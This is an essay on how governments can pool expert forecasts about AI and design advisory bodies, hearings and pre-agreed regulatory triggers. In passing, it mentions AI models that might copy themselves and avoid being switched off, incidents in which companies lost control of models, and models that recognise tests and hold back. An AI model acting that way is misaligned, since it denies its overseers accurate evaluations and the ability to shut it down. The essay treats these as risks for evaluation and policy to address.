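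Their most useful result for a busy official is that most of the improvement in best guesses came from asking experts for full ranges and combining them properly, which requires no seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians, as most people do, produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted pool. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

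Weights matter more when a panel is open to anyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to combine the answers of AI models. Simple averaging did well when every model was strong, but was fragile when the panel included unreliable ones. A committee that picks five careful forecasters can probably count them equally, but it has more reason to use weights if it must also include celebrities and company heads.

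### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament measures skill over months or years. The organisers publish questions with deadlines and exact rules for settling them. Participants give probabilities, update them as news arrives, and receive a score for each question. The organisers can then give more weight to people with good records. Philip Tetlock's team found its superforecasters this way, from more than 3,000 volunteers, in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011.

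Tournaments suit yes-or-no questions, for which Cooke's method is poorly developed. They also let anyone enter, and luck matters less as the number of questions grows. But they are slow, and officials may not trust a number from strangers. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and easier to use an analyst's account of what drives the outcome. A government should therefore pay participants for explaining their reasoning clearly as well as for accuracy.

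### Why medians work, and when they fail

The median of a group's answers to a question is at least as close to the truth as half the group's members are. If the truth is above the median, everyone below the median is further off, and vice versa. Different people tend to beat the median on different questions, so few beat it consistently. Extreme answers also affect the median less than they affect the average. If four people say 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% and a celebrity says 95%, the average is 41% but the median is 30%.

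Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If ten people's errors are equally large and independent, the typical error of their average is 32% of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 74%, and adding more people cannot bring it below 71%. Correlated errors limit medians in much the same way. Shared sources may be one reason the specialists' median predicted AI technical milestones too late. Doubling the size of such a panel would hardly help, but adding a few chip engineers or network-security staff with their own evidence might.

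Discussion among experts spreads good evidence, but it also makes their errors more alike. Collecting private estimates beforehand, as the IDEA protocol does, at least preserves a record of what each expert thought before hearing the others.

### Seed questions about AI

Hanea and Nane consider the best seed questions to be predictions in the same field as the main question, with answers that arrive soon after the experts have given theirs. AI offers plenty, and a government could draw on several parts of the problem:

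| Seed question, settled within a year | Longer question it bears on |
|---|---|
| How long a software task will the best model complete with 80% reliability, on METR's measure? | When AI will automate AI research |
| What will the best model score on research problems that the testers have kept secret? | Whether AI can do original science |
| How much electricity will new data centres draw? | How long companies can keep scaling up |
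| What share of hospitals will use AI to read scans without a radiologist? | How quickly jobs will change |

Questions about the past are harder to use because specialists will remember most published results. A government testing institute could avoid this problem by basing questions on its own unpublished results, provided nobody on the panel has seen them.

Seed questions that all depend on the same thing provide less information than their number suggests. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, re-examined three studies that had asked about similar quantities, such as the number of terrorist attacks, in several regions and periods. Their 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the exact figure depends on his assumptions. A single surprise, such as a worldwide rise in violence,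 could make a good judge look bad on many questions at once. A leap in language models would do the same on questions about AI benchmarks, and would make anyone who always predicts fast progress look better than they are. This is a good reason to include questions about electricity and hospitals as well.

In Calleo's simulations, correcting for this made the scores fairer but did not improve the pool's forecasts. Spreading weight across the panel beat equal weighting by 13–19%. Letting the analyst choose the best cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two people and gained little or nothing. Cooke and colleagues, using real panels and a different measure, found the largest gains where one expert got all the weight. With only a dozen related questions about AI, spreading the weight seems safer.

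Nobody knows whether people who forecast well one year ahead also forecast well for 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 persuasion tournament partly to find out, by comparing people's accuracy on forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so an answer is decades away. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which people who were good at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, a skill legislators often need. It would be reasonable to weight people by performance for forecasts a few years ahead, and for longer-range forecasts to weight them equally and publish the full spread of answers.

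The wording of a question can affect the combined estimate more than the weights given to each expert. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Specialists are probably less susceptible to this effect, but when a probability is likely to be very small, an official should ask for it in both forms before relying on either.

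### Experts whose models of the world differ

Suppose one expert expects AI to automate research between 2027 and 2029, and another expects it between 2055 and 2065. Averaging their ranges gives 2041 to 2047, which neither expects. Pooling their probabilities instead keeps two separate clusters of dates, so an official can see that the experts disagree and ask why.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, to find out why they disagreed. In the interview, Karger says the concerned group put the chance at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The researchers tested four explanations for the gap: that the groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, that they had different expectations for the next few years, that they had different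 expectations for the long run, or that they had different general worldviews.

By the end, the participants largely understood one another's arguments but had hardly changed their views. The researchers also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and asked how each answer would change people's minds. The best of these questions was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. Karger therefore rejects the first two explanations and finds significant evidence for the other two.

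The groups agreed on more than their headline figures of 25% and 0.1% suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, but a committee that heard only the headline figures would think the sceptics saw no danger.

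The one-point figure is also an average over the outcomes people expected, so it can hide questions that would matter a lot. The sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But such a finding would raise their estimate of extinction risk tenfold, to 1%. A government can therefore learn from a test like this even if most of its advisers expect it to find nothing.

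Disputes about AI capabilities seem easier to narrow than disputes about their effects on society. In a 2025 pilot with the institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. But even supposing that the acceleration happened, they disagreed strongly about whether it would bring extreme effects on society, such as energy use doubling or halving in a year. The groups were tiny, so these figures are only suggestive, but they give officials a reason to fund tests of AI on month-long research projects, and to expect that good results will not settle the argument about consequences.

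### Letting an outsider in

A famous outsider can join any of these pools on the same terms as everyone else: taking a code name, answering the seed questions, giving ranges in the standard format, and submitting estimates before seeing anyone else's. The organisers publish the weighting rule before they know the answers, so that neither the outsider's admirers nor critics can adjust it afterwards. Recruiters can also look beyond the obvious names, as in the reef study, where Hemming and colleagues asked each participant to nominate three people who wouldn't usually count as experts but might have some insight.

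Code names may not hide a well-known speaker who repeats a favourite argument, but private estimates and a fixed rule for combining them still limit the influence of his reputation. If his answers to the seed questions give him no weight, his evidence can still change other people's estimates during the discussion. If he declines to answer those questions, officials can leave his estimate out of the pool and examine his arguments as they would anyone else's.

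## Advisory bodies and rules for taking expert advice

Before anyone can pool experts' estimates, someone has to choose the experts, usually a minister, an agency or a committee chair. The rules they work under vary a great deal, and four questions help compare them: who selects the advisers, whether the advisers disclose their interests, whether readers can see where the advisers disagreed, and whether anyone later checks the advice against what happened.

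### Balance, conflicts and degrees of confidence

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of private citizens that advise the US executive branch. The president or an agency chooses the members, but must keep the group "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", announce its meetings and open most of them to the public. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because every member came from law enforcement. He halted its work and later required its report to carry a notice of the violation. Judges seldom impose such remedies, and some have held that "fairly balanced" is too vague for a court to enforce.

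A committee can be balanced and still know little about AI. If one member expects AI to stall and another expects it to take over the world, the committee has a range of views even if neither can read a model evaluation. The Act's openness does more good, because critics who have the minutes can point out what the members got wrong.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that often advises Congress, have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. They publish the names of proposed committee members and invite objections before confirming them. They drop anyone with a financial conflict unless they can't find the same expertise elsewhere, in which case they disclose the conflict. Outside reviewers, whose names the committee doesn't learn until publication, then criticise the draft. The conflict rules depend on somebody checking what members declare. In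 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members of the Academies' committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the Academies had not disclosed. The Academies disputed this.

Full studies by the National Academies often take more than a year, which is a long time in AI. They used a quicker format, a "rapid expert consultation", to examine AI's effect on cybersecurity, according to *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026).

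The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has done more than other advisory bodies to show readers how sure its authors are. Governments nominate most of the candidate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The authors use fixed terms for probabilities: "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. They rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. An AI panel could use the same terms to write that AI will *likely* complete month-long software projects by 2028 (medium confidence). A minister would then know that the panel sees at least a 66% chance of this and that the supporting evidence is only moderate.

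Readers don't always interpret likelihood terms as intended. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, people shown IPCC sentences typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and interpreted it more accurately when the number appeared beside the word. Careful wording also doesn't make up for a bad source. In its 2007 report, the IPCC gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner. The claim came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article quoting one glaciologist. The IPCC withdrew it in 2010.

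Climate science also offers a rare example of researchers checking old advice against outcomes. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007, several of them from IPCC reports, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with observed temperatures, and 14 were consistent after the researchers adjusted for actual emissions. This adjustment separates errors about the climate from errors about the economy. An AI panel could similarly separate forecasts about models from forecasts about how much companies would spend on them.

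### Expert on this question

American federal courts face the committee chair's problem in its purest form, because jurors know nothing about the subject and both sides pay for their own experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides whether jurors hear an expert at all. The side calling the witness must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The witness's specialised knowledge will help the jury with a fact in dispute.
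2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The witness has applied those methods reliably to this case.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, a 1999 Supreme Court case, shows how narrow the test is. A passenger died after a tyre blew out on a minivan. The family's expert, who had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years, examined the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. Nobody doubted his qualifications, but the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony because he couldn't show that his method reliably explained why *this* tyre had failed.

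A committee that followed this model would ask whether a witness has data and a method that can answer the question on the agenda, such as when AI will automate research, rather than whether she is an expert on AI. Gerken's guideline relies on witnesses to say when they are speaking outside their field, but under Rule 702 the judge checks whether or not they say so. Under a strict reading of the rule, an orthopaedic surgeon would have had difficulty testifying about HIV in saliva.

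The model has two weaknesses. Judges are laypeople too, and when Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges in the United States, only about one in twenty could clearly explain scientific ideas that the Supreme Court had told federal judges to apply, such as error rate. The rule also either admits testimony or excludes it, which suits a jury but not a legislature. A committee can hardly refuse to hear a union leader or a former president, but it can mark in the record which statements pass the four steps and which are opinions.

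### The AI bodies in late 2026

Several bodies now advise governments on AI, and they differ most in how they treat people who work for AI companies.

| Body | Members | Who selects them | Treatment of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts | The chair recruits writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Lists affiliations |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Members must disclose, but the founding rules don't require publication |
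| EU scientific panel | 60 | The European Commission, after a public call | Public declarations; no employees or contractors of AI providers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | The government hires them | Civil-service rules |
| US president's science advisers | 13 named in March 2026 | The president | Company heads may serve |

Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, including where researchers disagree, but does not recommend policies. Its writers have struggled to keep up with new developments. After they had finished the January 2025 edition, OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model, so Bengio added a note at the front. Later that year the team began issuing shorter updates between editions.

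Bengio also co-chairs the UN's panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. An official who finds the same warning in both reports should therefore not treat the second as fully independent confirmation. Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize and knows a great deal about disinformation, which the panel covers. But she is an outsider on how fast models will improve, so the official should look to other members on that question.

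The UN panel has unusually explicit founding rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to non-military AI, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and calls for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, which an earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, and UN officials don't review or approve the findings.

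The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026 as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its members affirm a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. This is honest, but readers can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted a given sentence. The IPCC's confidence terms would help.

The panel's main failure so far is political. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the selection had not been transparent, and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The complaint about transparency has some merit, since three UN-system bodies screened the applicants. The concern about ceding authority is odd,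 because the panel has no authority over anyone. But American companies build many of the most advanced models, and their government has told them it doesn't recognise this source of advice.

The EU's panel has more direct influence. Its members advise the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act and can send them a formal "qualified alert" about a model that poses a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission announced the 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics. The rules require each member to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

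On 9 October 2026 the European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Five days later Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The order of events suggests that the panel's advice influenced enforcement, but the officials might have asked the same questions without it.

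Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute test models themselves, often before release, so they don't have to rely on other people's evidence. They know current capabilities in a way that few professors can. But they depend on companies to grant access, and no law requires companies to do so. Such testing can also lead to fixes. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute's American counterpart had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

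The same centre has also shown how quickly such a body can decline. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. They may be right, but outsiders can't judge the centre's findings unless it publishes them.

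The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that Elon Musk and Sam Altman were missing. Only one member, the physicist John Martinis, works at a university, which the American Institute of Physics called a striking departure from earlier councils. The president can still appoint up to 11 more people.

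These members are qualified. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Huang, Sergey Brin of Google and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD as members of the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis is a Nobel laureate. The council may be as well informed as any group in the world about how many chips the industry can supply.

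But in October 2026 the president's AI task force commissioned a PCAST report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days, which would put its deadline in February 2027. Several PCAST members would be judging how tightly the government should control products that their own companies sell or supply, and Huang has already called warnings of extinction unscientific. The advisory committee act applies to PCAST, so a court could in theory review whether its views are fairly balanced.

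The testers and the advisers may also end up under the same official. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs PCAST, and the national cyber director. Kratsios would then be well placed to decide which the president hears about if the test results and PCAST's advice conflict.

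None of these bodies has to check how accurate its past advice was. The UN panel will publish its first full report in 2027 and could easily include twenty dated forecasts with probabilities, then grade them in 2028.

### Hearings and invitation-only forums

An open congressional hearing has almost no rules about what witnesses must know. The majority's chair picks most of them, and the minority usually picks one. In the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the three witnesses were the president of a trade association, the chief economist of a think tank and, for the minority, a governance scholar. Each swore to tell the truth and then had five minutes.

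The economist Samuel Hammond gave the only detailed account of where AI capabilities were heading. He cited METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes. After two more doublings, in about eight to 14 months, AI would be able to complete tasks that take people a full working day. He also called it plausible that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025.

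A chair applying Rule 702 wouldn't care that Hammond is an economist. She would accept the first forecast as a reasonable extension of published data, and perhaps call someone from METR to explain how closely the test tasks resemble real work. The second forecast came with no data that members could examine, and nobody can score it because "plausible" isn't a probability. The trade association's president, Kinsey Fabrizio, told members that "the law is clear" that merely processing content doesn't infringe copyright, while courts were still hearing cases on that question. The transcript presents all three statements in the same way.

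Hearings at least leave a record. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged senators to regulate AI, and two years later he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) compares the two appearances and attributes part of the change to the new administration's priorities. A senator who had looked up the earlier testimony could have asked Altman what he had learned about the technology since.

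The Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 were much harder to check. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine of them behind closed doors and chose the guests. Those at the first included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates, along with union leaders and a few researchers. Senators in the audience could not question them aloud. Schumer's defenders could say that privacy encouraged frankness and that the famous names drew more than 60 senators, far more than attend an ordinary hearing. But the only screening was the choice of guests, and the public saw prepared statements instead of the arguments. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" that called for $32 billion a year for AI research, but Congress passed no broad law to go with it.

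### How much evidence a rule needs

Even with better advice, governments still have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for advanced models, partly because it was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. He asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed a narrower law that reflected some of their recommendations, such as requiring companies to publish their safety plans. Supporters of the first bill saw the veto as a year's delay, while its critics thought it had led to a better law.

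One side of this dispute wants rules tied to demonstrated problems. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that developers should not have to prove their innocence of hypothetical harms, and prefers narrow laws based on transparency and liability. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, are more moderate. They want policy to be guided by evidence and also to help produce it, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test companies' models.

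Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof sounds neutral but favours inaction. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more research, with help from scientists such as Frederick Seitz. AI companies also hold most of the evidence. The UN panel likewise observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Its members also say that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. They call this an "evidence dilemma", a term Bengio's other report had already used.

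The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues mostly recommend rules that would generate information, such as registering models, reporting incidents and giving outside evaluators access, and Bommasani and colleagues want many of the same things. They still disagree about binding limits on systems that have not yet harmed anyone. Whether to impose those limits depends on how bad and how reversible the harm would be, and no advisory panel can decide that for an elected government.

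People can reasonably demand evidence only if they support collecting it. If an administration waits for proof of danger while its own testing centre publishes nothing, it ensures that the proof will come late.

### Two objections to structured advice

A formal panel is an obvious target for industry influence. Companies that can place two friendly experts on it may get more for their money than they would from a hundred lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbying relationships. Their employer, Public Citizen, campaigns for regulation, and they counted anyone who reported AI as an issue even once, but the corporate share would probably be large on any definition. The White House may go further than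 listening to companies and let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards, Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

Lobbyists can capture informal advice at least as easily as a formal panel, and with less chance that anyone will notice. Participants in Schumer's forums did not have to declare their interests. Under the EU's rule, anyone can look up each expert's declaration, and the Commission turns away people on a developer's payroll. This excludes those who know most about unreleased models, but the panel can recover much of their knowledge by questioning them as witnesses without giving them a say in its conclusions. The declarations should also cover grants from donors who fear AI, since a researcher whose institute depends on such money also stands to lose from a reassuring conclusion.

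Critics also object that expert panels exclude people who have a right to speak. Most citizens could never join the EU's panel, though all of them will live with the results. Sometimes they also know things that experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. The scientists had assumed that the soil would hold the radioactive caesium, as clay does, but the hills are acid peat, where grass keeps absorbing it. Farmers who knew how their sheep grazed complained that the scientists ignored them, as the sociologist Brian Wynne documented.

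Policymakers have good reason to hear from people about what they have seen. Joseph Gordon-Levitt can report what studios now put in actors' contracts, and a nurse can report what happens when a hospital's AI misses something, but that doesn't qualify either of them to predict what models will do in 2029. The EU has one body of scientists and another, the Advisory Forum, that represents interests. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the forum's members elected one co-chair from a digital-rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company. With two bodies, the scientists can say what a model does while the forum debates whether people should have to put up with it. Choosing which risks to study is itself a value judgment, though, so the forum should also have a say in the scientists' agenda.

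### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a test shows that AI has reached a given level. Such a *trigger* specifies the test, who runs it, the threshold, the action that follows and the conditions for lifting that action. People who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on a trigger. A sceptic who thinks AI won't complete a month-long project before 2050 should not mind a strict rule that applies only once AI has done so, and someone who expects that to happen next year gets the protection in time.

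Passing a law before it is needed can save a lot of time. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place by the time AI can handle tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. If it starts drafting a law only after a worrying test result, and the law takes 18 months, task length will grow between six and 23 times in the meantime. The government would have to start when AI can complete 27-hour tasks on the slower trend, or seven-hour tasks on the faster one, when many legislators would still think the danger remote. If the law already exists and takes two months to bring into force, the government can wait until AI can complete tasks of 113 to 131 hours, depending on the trend. Officials would then act on much better evidence, which partly resolves the evidence dilemma.

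The EU's AI Act already has a simple trigger that doesn't depend on the opinions of prominent people. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties. But computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

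Companies have set thresholds based on what their models can do. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. A year later, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. Adding safeguards is the sensible way to treat an unclear result. But companies can rewrite their own thresholds, and OpenAI has said that it may relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. As the UN panel points out, no outside body verifies where companies set their thresholds or whether a model has crossed them.

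Some models are harder to test, and the UN panel lists systems that have memorised the answers and systems that may recognise a test and hold back. A rule triggered only by a high score would reward holding back, so it should also cover cases where evaluators can't get a trustworthy result, for example by requiring the developer to treat the threshold as crossed until they can. Evaluators need rules too. The EU's AI Office has begun work on these in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a workshop about how skilled and independent outside testers should be.

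Choosing the threshold still takes judgment about the costs of acting and the losses that acting would avoid, and people will lobby over the choice. But they will have to lobby before anyone knows which company's model will cross the threshold first.
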